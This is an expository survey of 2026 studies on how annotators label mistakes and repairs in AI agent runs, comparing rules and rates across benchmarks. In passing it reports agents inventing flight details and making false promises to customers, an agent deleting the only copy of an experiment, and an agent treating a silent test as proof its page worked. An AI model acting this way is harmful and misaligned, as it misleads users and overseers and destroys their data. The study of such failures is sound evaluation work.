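# Repaired mistakes in successful AI agent runs

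## What counts as a repaired mistake in a successful run

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can act with, such as a command line, a web browser or an airline's booking system. A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary words, and the agent works towards it in steps. At each step it writes reasoning, takes an action (runs a command, clicks a button, sends a message) and receives feedback from its environment (the command's output, a new screenshot, an error message). A run is the full record of one agent's attempt at one task. In research papers, a run is also called a trajectory or a trace.

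Feedback matters because the agent chooses each action in the light of everything that has happened so far. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write this as

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\le t})$$

where $g$ is the goal, $\tau_{\le t}$ is the record of the run up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing the next action $a_{t+1}$. The record includes the agent's own wrong steps. A false belief from step 3 may still be there at step 30, with a good deal built on top of it. But any error message that step 3 provoked is in the record too, and the agent can act on that.

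When the agent stops, a final check marks the run as passed or failed. On Terminal-Bench, a standard set of command-line tasks for testing agents, the check is a suite of automatic tests on the state in which the agent left the machine. The tests don't score the steps the agent took to get there, so a run can pass even if the agent made many errors along the way. Zhao, Li and colleagues found in *Failure as a Process* (2026) that 71% of successful Terminal-Bench runs recovered from at least one error. If that figure is even roughly right, a typical successful run includes an error and a recovery.

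### Mistakes and failures

A mistake is an event at a step, while a failure is the outcome of a run. Zhao and colleagues make this distinction, using "error" for the event, and "error" and "mistake" mean the same thing here. A run can pass despite several mistakes, or fail without anyone being able to identify the step that caused the failure.

Duan and colleagues take their definition from the engineering of dependable computer systems, where an error is an incorrect state that may lead to a failure. This definition is useful because a mistake usually leaves an incorrect state behind, such as a broken file, text in the wrong box, or a wrong assumption in the agent's own notes. A repair has to deal with that state, and avoiding the same mistake next time may not be enough.

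A mistake counts as repaired here if the same agent later removes it, or its effect on the task, without outside help. Help from a person or a hint from a separate monitoring program counts as an intervention. Retry and reflection routines built into the agent are part of the agent, so mistakes they correct count as repaired.

### A flight search, step by step

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 runs on web and desktop tasks. In one run, an agent is searching for a flight on the Delta Air Lines website. At step 3 it should select the departure airport field, but it selects the browser's address bar instead, and at step 4 it types "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, there. It recognises the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens Delta's site and resumes the search.

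The mistake's onset is at step 3, its recognition at step 5, and its repair at step 8. Step 4 continues the first mistake rather than adding a second, because typing the airport code would have been correct if the right field had been active. The repair came five steps after the onset and three steps after the recognition. If the run had stopped at step 6, it would have contained a mistake that the agent had recognized but not yet repaired.

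An agent can repair a mistake without showing that it recognized it. Duan and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement. It keeps switching between the two product pages, learning nothing new, and then picks the product that qualifies. The mistake is repaired because the agent has left the loop and resumed the task, even though it never remarked that it had been going in circles.

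None of these marks depends on how the run ended. An agent with Delta's site open again could still enter the wrong date or give up. Duan and colleagues therefore record the repair of a particular mistake separately from the completion of the task, and a failed run can contain a repaired mistake.

### Four kinds of run

Runs fall into four kinds, depending on whether they contain a mistake and whether they passed. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,518 runs this way in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The runs came from software repair, terminal work and data analysis in biology, and some took as many as 200 steps. Human annotators looked for the first step in each run where the agent went wrong. The two counts marked "about" are calculated from rates in the same paper.

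| | No mistake identified | At least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | about 800 runs | 343 runs |
| **Failed** | 588 runs | about 780 runs |

The annotators marked no mistake in 588 failures because they found no single step that was plainly wrong given what the agent knew at the time. In these runs, the trouble built up over several weak decisions. "No mistake" in such a table always means that no step counted as a mistake under the annotators' rule, not that the run was faultless.

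The 343 passes with a mistake make up 14% of all runs. Any success with a repaired mistake must be in this group, but some of these runs may have passed with the mistake still in place.

### Passing with the mistake still in place

An agent can pass without repairing its mistake when the final check does not cover what the mistake damaged. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, a run passes if the agent's change to the code passes the project's tests. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored 1,136 passing runs for the quality of the work and put 122 of them in a bottom tier called Lucky Passes. They class 41 of the 122 as incomplete implementations, in which the agent fixed part of the bug and left the rest unrepaired, but passed because the tests did not exercise the rest. The sorting relies on automatic signals, such as how little of the run overlaps with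 other successful solutions, so the figure of 41 is an estimate, though it is plausible that runs pass this way.

In customer service, the booking records can end up correct even though the agent told the customer something false. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied agents that handle requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Among the airline runs that passed, they found agents that miscalculated refunds, invented flight details, or promised an action once the customer had confirmed it and then never carried it out. A later message correcting the refund would have been a repair, but without one the mistake remains unrepaired even though the run passes.

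Runs like these are easy to miscount as recoveries, because an annotator who knows that a run contains a mistake and that it passed may naturally conclude that the agent corrected the mistake. Rahman and colleagues build this conclusion into their definition, under which a run with a first mistake "recovers" if it still solves the task. They require a solution because an agent that goes back to taking sensible steps has not rescued the run if the task stays unsolved. They also count a step as a mistake only if it leads away from every path that could still solve the task, so a genuine solution does imply that the agent found some way back.

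A run can pass the final check without solving the task. In one of their examples, an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. No later step could have repaired the deletion, so the run cannot be a recovery from it. But a count based on outcomes would list it as a recovery if the annotators had flagged the deletion, and as a clean pass if they had not.

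The terminal study has the same gap. Zhao and colleagues report a recovery in some successful runs and no observable mistake in all the others, which leaves no category for a run that passed with an unrepaired mistake. Perhaps none of their 610 successful runs was of this kind, but more likely a few were counted in one of the two groups.

Stricter rules help only partly. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) instruct their annotator not to record a recovery merely because the task succeeded; the run must show the correction and some evidence that it worked. But they also forbid the label "unresolved" for any run that passed, so they have no label for a demonstrated mistake that the agent never corrected in such a run.

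Counting every passing run with a mistake as a recovery can make an agent look better at recovering when the final check becomes more lenient, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. Suppose that of 100 passing runs, 40 had no mistake, 40 had a mistake that the agent repaired, and 20 had a mistake that it left in place. The true share of passing runs with a repair is 40%, but this method gives 60%. If a more lenient check lets ten more runs with unrepaired mistakes pass, the true share falls to 40 in 110, or 36%, while the share counted as recoveries rises to 70 in 110, or 64%.

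A single run can contain both repaired and unrepaired mistakes. An agent may fix a broken command at step 5 and leave a gap in its code at step 20. The run then counts towards the share of successes with a repair, since that requires only one repaired mistake, but saying only that the agent recovered would be misleading. It is therefore safer to label individual mistakes as "repaired" or "unrepaired" than to label whole runs.

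### What does not count as a mistake

Counts of repaired mistakes can also be too high if they treat ordinary work as error. Agents take many steps that lead nowhere, and most of these are harmless or necessary.

Exploration is the most common kind of step that doesn't directly advance a task but isn't a mistake. Xie and colleagues describe a task in which an agent must make a physics simulation run in at most 60% of its original time without changing the result. The agent begins by reading the model file and timing the original simulation. Neither step speeds up the simulation, but an agent should look around before acting. An agent that opens two irrelevant files before finding the relevant one hasn't made a mistake that needs repair.

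A failed search differs from looking around because the agent tries something that does not work. In the same task, the agent lengthened the simulation's time step, which saved time but changed the final state too much. It looked for other ways to save time and eventually cut the running time to 49% of the original by using a different solver with fewer iterations. Testing the longer time step was a reasonable experiment with a negative result. It would have become a mistake if the agent had submitted the inaccurate model. Whether a step is a mistake depends on what the agent knew when it acted, so a step that proves useless may still have been reasonable.

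Tool noise consists of the warnings, timeouts and error messages that any computer produces. These messages come from the environment, so only the agent's interpretation of them can be a mistake. In one of Zhao and colleagues' terminal runs, the agent had to set up a shared directory. It began its command with `sudo`, a program that runs other commands with administrator's rights. The system replied `sudo: not found`, which meant only that the program was not installed. The agent mistakenly concluded that it lacked permission and then built the directory in the wrong place.

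A mistake can count even if it produces no error message. In another of their runs, the agent ran a command at step 2 to move into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong directory, and nothing on the screen suggested a problem until step 23. Counting error messages in this run would place the mistake 21 steps late.

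### Three questions about repair

In the simplest model of long tasks, every step has the same chance of a mistake, and any mistake is fatal. With a 1% chance per step, an agent would complete a 100-step task $0.99^{100}$ of the time, or about 37%. This model may not hold if agents repair some of their mistakes, because an agent can then make a mistake without failing the run. It is then unclear how the chance of failing changes as tasks get longer.

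A run can pass the final check with unrepaired mistakes, such as a half-fixed bug, a false promise to a customer or a deleted experiment. How much does a success rate leave out as a result, and does the amount differ between agents?

A successful run is not evidence that an agent can recover from mistakes if the agent made none, or if it passed without repairing the one it made. Even a real repair may be due more to a clear error message than to the agent, so a success that includes a repair doesn't necessarily show an ability to recover.

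## How annotators label mistakes and repairs

Annotators label mistakes and repairs in four stages. They divide the record of a run into units, mark the units that contain mistakes, decide whether the agent repaired each mistake, and settle their disagreements. Research groups make different choices at every stage, so two groups can count different numbers of mistakes in the same run.

Three more collections of labelled runs help show the range of choices. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) labels several thousand runs by coding agents on bug reports and terminal tasks. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labels 1,000 runs by agents that answer questions, call software tools or serve simulated customers. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) labels 2,790 runs by agents that research a question on the web and write an answer.

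### Cutting the record into units

Annotators most often label individual steps. Rahman and colleagues ask annotators to judge only the agent's thought and action in each step, not the resulting observation. Li and colleagues define a step as one executed command.

Wang and colleagues use a larger unit, the span, which is a stretch of work on one local aim, such as finding a source or comparing two candidates. A new span begins when the agent changes what it is searching for or checking. Retries and reworded searches with the same aim stay in one span. Runs in their benchmark average about 12 spans.

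Duan and colleagues label error events, which can span many steps. If the agent fixes an error on its third attempt, all three attempts belong to one event. If the same error comes back after a verified repair, it counts as a new event.

Xie and colleagues use the coarsest unit, the whole run. They assign each run one state in each of five categories: planning, tool use, implementation, verification and resource management. If an agent fixes one bug in its code but leaves another that contributes to the run's failure, they label implementation "unresolved" and do not record the repair.

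Whether annotators count wrong steps or error events affects any rate calculated from the labels. An agent that runs the same failing command four times before correcting it may have four wrong steps but only one error event. Dividing repairs by wrong steps would then give a much lower repair rate than dividing by events.

The choice of runs to label also affects the share of successes found to contain a mistake. Li and colleagues dropped 1,958 successful runs shorter than ten steps, because such runs are usually trivial and of little use for studying failure. Short runs offer few chances to make a mistake, so that share is probably higher among the runs they kept than among all the successes they started with.

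### Marking wrong steps

Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake if it meets three conditions:

- The agent commits to something that changes the state of the task, and does not merely read or inspect.
- The step is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, without the benefit of hindsight.
- The step sends the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Opening an irrelevant file does not meet the first condition, and a sensible experiment with a bad result does not meet the second. The third condition rules out harmless slips, but a mistake can still meet it if a later step offsets the harm.

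Li and colleagues define an incorrect step in almost the same words, but their annotators find mistakes by working backwards. In a failed run, they start from the failing test, identify the step that produced the error, and trace it back through earlier decisions to the first one that led to it. They mark ambiguous steps, such as a partly correct patch, as incorrect.

This method starts from a failure, so Li and colleagues use different labels for successful runs. Annotators mark redundant steps, such as reading the same file twice, and "trial-and-error" steps, which the agent later reverts or replaces. A trial-and-error step may be a mistake or a reasonable first attempt that the agent improved on. The label depends on what the agent did later, whereas Rahman and colleagues ask what the agent knew at the time. Trial-and-error steps therefore overlap with repaired mistakes, but counting them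 does not give the number of repaired mistakes.

Fan and colleagues give every step one of three labels: +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. They include the 0 label because an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to try things out. For example, a step that hits a dead link at a valid web address is labeled 0, but repeating a failed action without a real change of approach is labeled −1.

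After an agent makes a mistake, annotators also label every later step that depends on it −1, until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves to a subtask that the mistake does not affect. For example, if an agent misreads a price at step 2 and then uses it in correct arithmetic at steps 3 and 4, all three steps get a −1. This rule stops annotators from giving credit for sound work that relies on a mistake, but it makes the number of −1 labels depend on how long the agent took to correct itself as well as how often it went wrong.

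Wang and colleagues define an error as a mistaken, unsupported or premature judgement that affects the path to the answer. For example, a research agent may guess which person a question refers to and search on that basis. The guess becomes an error when the agent treats it as established without enough evidence. Failed searches, tentative hypotheses and mistakes the agent recovered from are not errors by themselves. An error label in a run that ended with the right answer therefore usually marks a problem the agent did not repair.

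In the terminal study by Zhao and colleagues, the labeling rules are most detailed for failed runs. Annotators mark three steps in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. They choose the decisive error in hindsight, and it need not be the first error in the run.

It is less clear what counted as an error in a successful run. Zhao and colleagues say they looked for "recovery episodes following decisive errors" in these runs, but they define a decisive error as the one that determines the eventual failure, and a successful run has no such error. They define an error in general as a problematic event at a step, which leaves open how serious the problem had to be. They found that 71% of successful runs recovered from an error, but such a recovery is much more ordinary if a mistyped command was enough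 to count than if the agent had to be on course to fail.

### Deciding whether the agent repaired a mistake

Rahman and colleagues use the simplest rule, which depends only on whether the run solved the task, so annotators don't have to judge the later steps.

Fan and colleagues' labels come closer to recording the repair itself, because a step gets a +1 if it identifies an earlier error and takes suitable action to address it. However, a series of −1 labels can end without a repair, as it does when an agent abandons the broken subtask and starts an unrelated one.

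Duan and colleagues write a separate test for each error event. The test describes an observable sign that the error, or the obstacle it created, is gone. If an agent typed into the wrong field, the sign might be that the right field now contains the right text. The repair happens at the first step whose observed state meets the test. The agent may meet it by undoing its action or by finding another valid route.

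An error can count as repaired even if the agent never acknowledges it. In 172 of the 725 repaired events, the annotators could see that the error was gone but could not find where the agent recognized it. Requiring recognition would have excluded about a quarter of the repairs.

Such tests depend on what the log contains. The desktop logs included screenshots from before and after each action. The web logs did not, so annotators had to rely on the feedback after each action and on stored details of the page elements the agent had selected. An agent could have corrected a mistake on a web page without leaving enough evidence for the annotators to count the repair.

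Xie and colleagues set the strictest rule. To use the label "recovered", an annotator must cite the turns that show the error, the action that corrected it, and later evidence that the correction worked. If the evidence is missing, the label is "uncertain".

One case study shows why an agent's own report is not enough. The task was to build a web page that would open an alert box automatically, even after a filter had removed dangerous code. The agent's page contained only a link that someone would have to click. The agent noticed this, but then ran a test script that finished without printing any result, and took the lack of output as proof that the page worked. When a differently trained model continued from the same point and opened the page in a real browser, no alert appeared.

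Duan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both require observable evidence, but their rules can lead to different labels when an agent stops making a mistake without clearly correcting it. Under Duan and colleagues' rule, the shopping agent that eventually stopped switching between two product pages has recovered. Under Xie and colleagues' rule, an annotator would also have to identify an action that corrected the error, and might not find one.

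### One run under four rules

In the following invented run, an agent has to calculate the average July temperature of several cities in degrees Celsius, save the averages in a report, and name the hottest city in a short summary. The table applies four of the rules to this run, although their developers wrote some for other kinds of task.

| Step | What the agent does | Duan and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
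|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | | | | |
| 2 | Writes a script that expects commas between the values, as is usual for this file type; it fails to load the data | | | trial and error | |
| 3 | Looks at the data and finds semicolons and a column called `temp_f` | | | | |
| 4 | Rewrites the script for semicolons but averages the Fahrenheit column without converting it | error begins | −1 | trial and error | |
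| 5 | Runs the script, which saves the report | | −1 | trial and error | |
| 6 | Writes the summary, which reads "Madrid, 77°C" | | −1 | trial and error | |
| 7 | Realizes that 77 cannot be Celsius and adds the conversion | recognition | +1 | | |
| 8 | Runs the script again, replacing the report | | | | |
| 9 | Rewrites the summary, which now reads "Madrid, 25°C" | repair | | | |
| 10 | Submits the work, which passes | | | | |
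| | **Mistakes or marked steps** | **1** | **3** | **4** | **0** |

Duan and colleagues would record one event, from step 4 to step 9, when both files are right. Fan and colleagues would add steps 5 and 6, because both depend on the missing conversion. Li and colleagues would also label step 2, even though expecting commas was reasonable, because the agent later replaced that script. Wang and colleagues would mark nothing, because the agent corrected the error before it reached the answer.

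The column name had shown at step 3 that the temperatures were in Fahrenheit, so step 4 was wrong given the evidence available at the time. Rahman and colleagues would label step 4 as the first mistake. They would score the run as recovered because it passed.

Now suppose the agent submits its work straight after step 6, and the tests check only whether both files exist and have the right format. The run passes with a summary that gives Madrid an average of 77°C. Rahman and colleagues would still score it as recovered, and Duan and colleagues would record one unrepaired error. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, the count would rise from zero to at least one, because the false figure is now in the answer. But the number of trial-and-error steps would fall from four to one, even though the run is worse, because the agent never replaced the work it did at steps 4 to 6.

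### Who labels the runs, and how well they agree

Reading runs of this length takes a long time. Wang and colleagues' seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on it. Many groups therefore have language models write a first draft, which people then check.

In the terminal study, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and human annotators reviewed the whole run and finalized every label. Wang and colleagues had two models propose possible errors, and two experts then checked the proposals against the run and added what was missing. Duan and colleagues also used two models, and three researchers then independently checked every label. Where the models had disagreed, the three reread the entire run and discussed it until they agreed. Xie and colleagues used one model and then verified its labels by hand. Li and colleagues labelled the runs themselves, with access to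 the reference solution and the agent's environment.

Two people can agree often without judging well. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues used to train a model, 90.6% of the steps are correct. Two annotators who labelled at random, each calling 90.6% of steps correct, would agree about 83% of the time ($0.906^2 + 0.094^2$). Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

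Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the annotators agreed, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each of them used each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement on about 53% of steps, and the annotators achieved about 77% of the possible improvement over chance.

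| Source | What the annotators had to agree on | Kappa | Runs labelled twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Whether the run contains a mistake | 0.77 | all |
| Rahman and colleagues | Which step is the first mistake | 0.73 | all |
| Fan and colleagues | The label of each step | 0.767 | all |
| Zhao and colleagues | The main labels for failed runs | 0.78 to 0.94 | all failed runs |
| Li and colleagues | The decision that set off the failure | 0.73 | a random 15% |

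The highest values in the table are for the times of the three marked steps in the terminal study, where kappa is at least 0.94. This is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, so two annotators who choose steps 7 and 8 count as mostly agreeing. It can't be compared directly with the 0.73 that Rahman and colleagues report for the first mistake. Zhao and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for the causes of the decisive errors.

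The terminal study reports no agreement figures for its successful runs. Zhao and colleagues describe two independent annotators in their general procedure, which may have applied to all 1,794 runs. But when they discuss label quality, they say only that two people independently annotated every failed run. They give a kappa for causes and times, which were also labeled only in failed runs. The reliability of the labels behind the finding that 71% of successes recovered from an error is therefore unknown.

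The trial-and-error labels of Li and colleagues have the same weakness, because their kappa measures agreement on the origin of failures. Only Rahman and colleagues and Fan and colleagues measured agreement on mistakes in both successful and failed runs. No figure in the table shows how often two people agreed that an agent had repaired a particular mistake.

Kappa can also be too high when both annotators start from the same draft. If a model proposes the wrong step and both people accept it, they agree perfectly on a wrong label. Fan and colleagues showed their annotators reference labels from three models. Each model matched the final labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 89%, so these annotators did not simply copy the models' labels.

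The datasets are not fully independent. Zhao and colleagues took most of their runs from the public release by Li and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues reused that release along with other existing collections. The Rahman group's own annotators located the first mistake in every run, but for the remaining steps the group checked and standardized the labels that came with the data. If these three groups find similar patterns, part of the reason may be that they studied some of the same runs.

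### Why people still check the models' labels

Rahman and colleagues gave six language models the failed runs in their benchmark and asked them to find the first mistake in each without human help. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on software repair, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 had the best on terminal tasks, at 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted the labels for the terminal study, found the exact step in 7.2% of the software runs and 24.6% of the terminal runs. Drafting labels for human review is a different task, but the result suggests that the reviewers in that study had many errors to correct.

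GPT-5.5 located the first mistake to within three steps in 48.7% of the software runs, and the best model on terminal tasks did so in 54.2%. The biology runs were much shorter, and the best model there found the exact step in 63.2% of them.

Ambiguity in the human labels explains only part of the gap. Raw agreement is never lower than kappa, so a kappa of 0.73 means that the two annotators gave the same answer at least 73% of the time. The models' instructions may explain some of the rest. The models had to look for an error that "directly contributes to a wrong outcome" or prevents a solution. This is narrower than the annotators' rule and could have led the models to skip the first wrong step and choose a later, more damaging one.

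For counting mistakes in successful runs, false alarms matter more than whether a model finds the exact step. The benchmark contains 180 terminal runs in which the annotators found no mistake. Based on the detection rates that Rahman and colleagues report, GPT-5.5 flagged about 144 of these runs (80%). Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms of the six models but still flagged about half. Some of these flags may be real mistakes that the annotators missed. But using one of these models alone to count the terminal runs that contain a mistake would probably give a figure that is far too high.

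The direction of the bias depends on the task and the question. When Fan and colleagues asked 20 models to label every step, the models tended to call steps correct and had trouble distinguishing neutral exploration from mistakes. It would therefore be hard to correct a model's count by adding or subtracting a fixed share.

Models are also unreliable at classifying agents' mistakes. Rahman and colleagues had two models sort the labelled mistakes into 88 categories, and the kappa between the two models was only 0.30. It rose to 0.66 when the categories were grouped into ten families, such as planning or memory, and Rahman and colleagues draw no conclusions from the finer categories.

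Models find mistakes more accurately when the log is better prepared. Li and colleagues asked three models to find all the wrong or useless steps in a run, and scored them by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the labelled steps and flags few others. The models scored between 16% and 19% with the raw log, and between 46% and 48% with an index that summarized each step and showed which ones had changed the state of the machine. Training also helps. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labelled runs located first mistakes better than the much larger models they had tested. More recent models may also do better than these six.

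## How often successful runs contain mistakes

Published figures for the share of successful runs that contain a mistake range from 4% to 71%. Differences in tasks and agents explain part of this range. But the 71% and 23% figures cover the same benchmark and largely the same models, so much of the difference between them must come from what the annotators counted as a mistake.

### Terminal tasks

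The 71% comes from Zhao and colleagues, who collected runs by seven language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model worked in three scaffolds, making 21 agents. A scaffold is the program that passes a model's commands to the machine and returns the output. The researchers kept the 89 of Terminal-Bench's 240 tasks for which they had a run from every agent. After they removed 75 broken runs, 1,794 remained, of which 610 passed.

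The agent recovered from at least one error in about 433 of the 610 passing runs (71%). The other 177 or so (29%) contained no observable mistake. The margin of error on the 71% would be about four percentage points either way if the runs were independent. It is somewhat larger in practice, because the runs come from at most 89 tasks and attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how many mistakes a successful run contained, but the 29% allows a rough estimate. If mistakes occur at random across runs, with an average of $\lambda$ per run, the share of runs with none is $e^{-\lambda}$. Setting this equal to 0.29 gives $\lambda \approx 1.24$. The true average is probably higher, because real mistakes tend to cluster, which leaves more runs without any for the same total.

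The 23% is Rahman and colleagues' figure for terminal work. They also found mistakes in 44% of successful runs in software repair and 4% in biology. Across all three kinds of task, 343 of about 1,150 successful runs (30%) contained a mistake.

These numbers are approximate. Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent, with 600 software runs in its benchmark but only 565 in the collection they were selected from. The 4% for biology is about two runs out of 50.

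The two sets of terminal runs are very similar. The Rahman group's runs use five models and two scaffolds, all of which are among the seven models and three scaffolds that Zhao and colleagues studied. The runs average 33 steps in one set and 35 in the other, and about 37% passed in one and 34% in the other. Both groups took many runs from the same public release. The small differences between the sets could not explain a threefold gap in how often successful runs contain a mistake.

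The labelling rules could explain the difference, because Rahman and colleagues count only serious wrong turns, while Zhao and colleagues may have counted minor slips too. Zhao and colleagues also report that 74% of successful runs contained an observable error signal, such as an error message, which is close to the 71% that contained a recovery. Perhaps their annotators mostly recorded errors that had already produced such a signal, although the two percentages may not describe the same runs.

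If the looser rule also catches every run the stricter one does, only about a third of the successful terminal runs with a recovery (23% out of 71%) had gone badly wrong. In the rest, the agent recovered from something less serious. Even a third may be too high, because the 23% includes runs that passed with the mistake still in place.

### Research tasks

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 questions from three benchmarks, using each model in two agent frameworks. Of the 2,790 runs, 1,890 contained at least one error span, a stretch of work that annotators marked as wrong. Error spans appeared in 36.9% of the successful runs and 97.3% of the failed ones. These figures imply that about 1,365 runs succeeded and that about 504 of those contained an error. Errors made up 6.3% of the spans in successful runs, compared with 17.4% in failed runs.

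The 36.9% and 71% figures measure nearly opposite things. Wang and colleagues' rule leaves out recovered mistakes, so an error span in a successful run usually marks something that was still wrong when the agent answered.

Suppose a question asks for a scientist who meets four conditions. The agent checks three, assumes the fourth, and names the right person. The annotators would mark the unchecked assumption, but the final check would pass the answer. The run would succeed without the agent repairing the mistake, because it never noticed that it had guessed.

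Other results from the same labels fit this reading. The most common fault was a gap in the evidence, and runs with such a gap failed less often than runs with several of the rarer faults, which makes sense because an unsupported claim can still be true. The annotators also marked errors in 51.8% of the spans in which an agent wrote its final answer, but in only 2.9% of those in which it searched for information. An error in the final answer comes too late for the agent to repair. However, these rates cover both successful and failed runs, and the failed runs probably contribute most of the errors.

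Wang and colleagues interpret the 36.9% as evidence that agents can recover from local mistakes or reach the right answer despite unsupported claims. The second explanation fits their labelling rule much better, because the rule excludes recovered mistakes "by themselves". That qualifier means some recoveries may still be included. For example, an annotator might have marked an early wrong commitment that shaped several later spans before the agent abandoned it.

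The 36.9% therefore mostly measures how often successful runs have mistakes left in place, and it gives little information about repair. It is also a minimum for the share of successful research runs with any mistake. The full share would include runs in which the agent repaired every mistake, which nobody has counted.

### Errors per run in coding tasks

*Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), by Snorkel AI, which supplies datasets and training environments to AI developers, counts errors instead of runs. Snorkel analysed 1,805 runs by eight models on 99 coding tasks. It used a language model to extract about 4,000 errors from the logs and label whether the agent recovered from each. It reports no human check of these labels.

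Runs that passed contained 2.09 errors on average, and the agents recovered from 95.0% of them. Runs that failed contained 2.71 errors on average, and the agents recovered from 73.5%. Snorkel concludes that passed and failed runs differ mainly in how often agents recover from their errors, and much less in how many errors they make.

Multiplying the figures out gives a slightly different picture:

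| | Errors per run | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | 2.09 | 1.99 | 0.10 |
| **Failed** | 2.71 | 1.99 | 0.72 |

Agents recovered from the same number of errors in both groups, so the groups differ only in the number of unrecovered errors. This may mean, as Snorkel suggests, that the failed runs needed more recovery than the agents could manage. Or the failed runs may have contained the usual two fixable errors plus, in many cases, one that no agent could have fixed. The labels may also be partly circular, because the model that assigns them reads the whole log, and a bad ending may make it more likely to label an error unrecovered.

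Recovery rates varied widely with the kind of error. Errors in using the command line were the most common, with 1,562 cases or 37% of the total, and agents recovered from 85% of them, compared with 35% of network errors. When a file lacked permission to execute, agents recovered in 96% of cases, typically by adding the permission. When the system could not find another machine's network address, they recovered in 16% of 38 cases.

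In the first case, the error message shows what is wrong, the fix is standard, and the failed command did no damage. In the second, the other machine may not exist, and the agent can do little about that. So the same agent could look good or bad at recovery depending on which errors its tasks produce.

Many of these network errors are tool noise rather than mistakes by the agent, so they inflate the 2.09 figure. Extracting errors from logs probably misses many mistakes that produce no message, which would lower the figure. Snorkel also gives exactly 2.09 as the average over all runs of Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the fewest errors, which may be a coincidence or a mistake in the report.

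Snorkel AI does not report what share of passed runs contained an error. If errors fell on runs at random, an average of 2.09 per run would mean that $1 - e^{-2.09}$, or 88%, of runs had at least one. The real share is probably lower because the errors cluster. One of the 99 tasks, an exercise in exploiting a program's memory, produced 217 errors, about 5% of the total. Rahman and colleagues also found clustering within runs, where a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong.

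### Desktop and web tasks

Duan and colleagues found at least one error in 727 of their 1,259 desktop and web runs (58%). They do not report what share of successful runs contained an error, but their other results are enough to estimate a rough minimum.

The paper reports the completion rates of runs in which the agent repaired all, some or none of its errors, and the average share of errors repaired in successful and unsuccessful runs. If agents repaired about half of the errors in the "some" group, these figures imply that roughly 250 of the 727 runs with errors succeeded. Even if all 532 runs without errors also succeeded, about 32% of successful runs (250 of 782) would have contained an error. Some of the 532 surely failed, so the true share is higher.

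In successful runs that contained errors, agents repaired an average of 71.9% of the errors. More than a quarter remained at the end, compared with 5% in Snorkel's passed runs. Snorkel's runs had many routine command-line errors, which are easy to fix and may explain part of this gap.

### The shares side by side

| Source and task | Successful runs | Successes with a mistake | Failures with a mistake | What counts in a success |
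|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, terminal | 610 of 1,794 | 71% | all, by design | errors the agent recovered from |
| Rahman and colleagues, terminal | about 670 of 1,851 | 23% | 57% | serious wrong turns, repaired or not |
| Rahman and colleagues, software repair | about 420 of 565 | 44% | 50% | serious wrong turns, repaired or not |
| Rahman and colleagues, biology | about 50 of 102 | 4% | 72% | serious wrong turns, repaired or not |
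| Wang and colleagues, web research | about 1,365 of 2,790 | 36.9% | 97.3% | mostly mistakes left in place |
| Duan and colleagues, desktop and web | not reported | at least about 32% | not reported | errors, repaired or not |
| Snorkel AI, coding | not reported | not reported (2.09 errors per run) | not reported (2.71 errors per run) | errors extracted from logs |

The failures column gives some idea of how strict each rule is. Wang and colleagues found at least one error in all but 2.7% of failed research runs, while Rahman and colleagues found no single mistake in 43% of failed terminal runs. A rule that lenient will also miss many mistakes in successful runs.

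Only the three rows from Rahman and colleagues use the same rule, so they are the best basis for comparing kinds of task. Among successful runs, 44% contain a mistake in software repair and 23% in terminal work. The biology row contains too few mistakes to support a strong conclusion.

### Why the share differs between tasks

It is tempting to conclude that agents make about half as many mistakes in terminal work as in software repair. The data do not support this, because a mistake appears among the successes only if the run survives it. Let $m$ be the share of all runs that contain a mistake, $r$ the success rate of those runs, and $c$ the success rate of runs without one. The share of successes with a mistake is then

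$$\frac{m\,r}{m\,r + (1-m)\,c}$$

The counts from Rahman and colleagues give approximate values for all three:

| | $m$ | $r$ | $c$ | Share of successes with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software repair** | 46% | 72% | 77% | 44% |
| **Terminal** | 45% | 19% | 51% | 23% |

Agents made a mistake in almost the same share of software and terminal runs. Most software runs with a mistake still passed, but most terminal runs with one failed, so they aren't counted among the successful runs. If terminal runs with a mistake had passed as often as software runs with one, about 53% of successful terminal runs would have contained a mistake.

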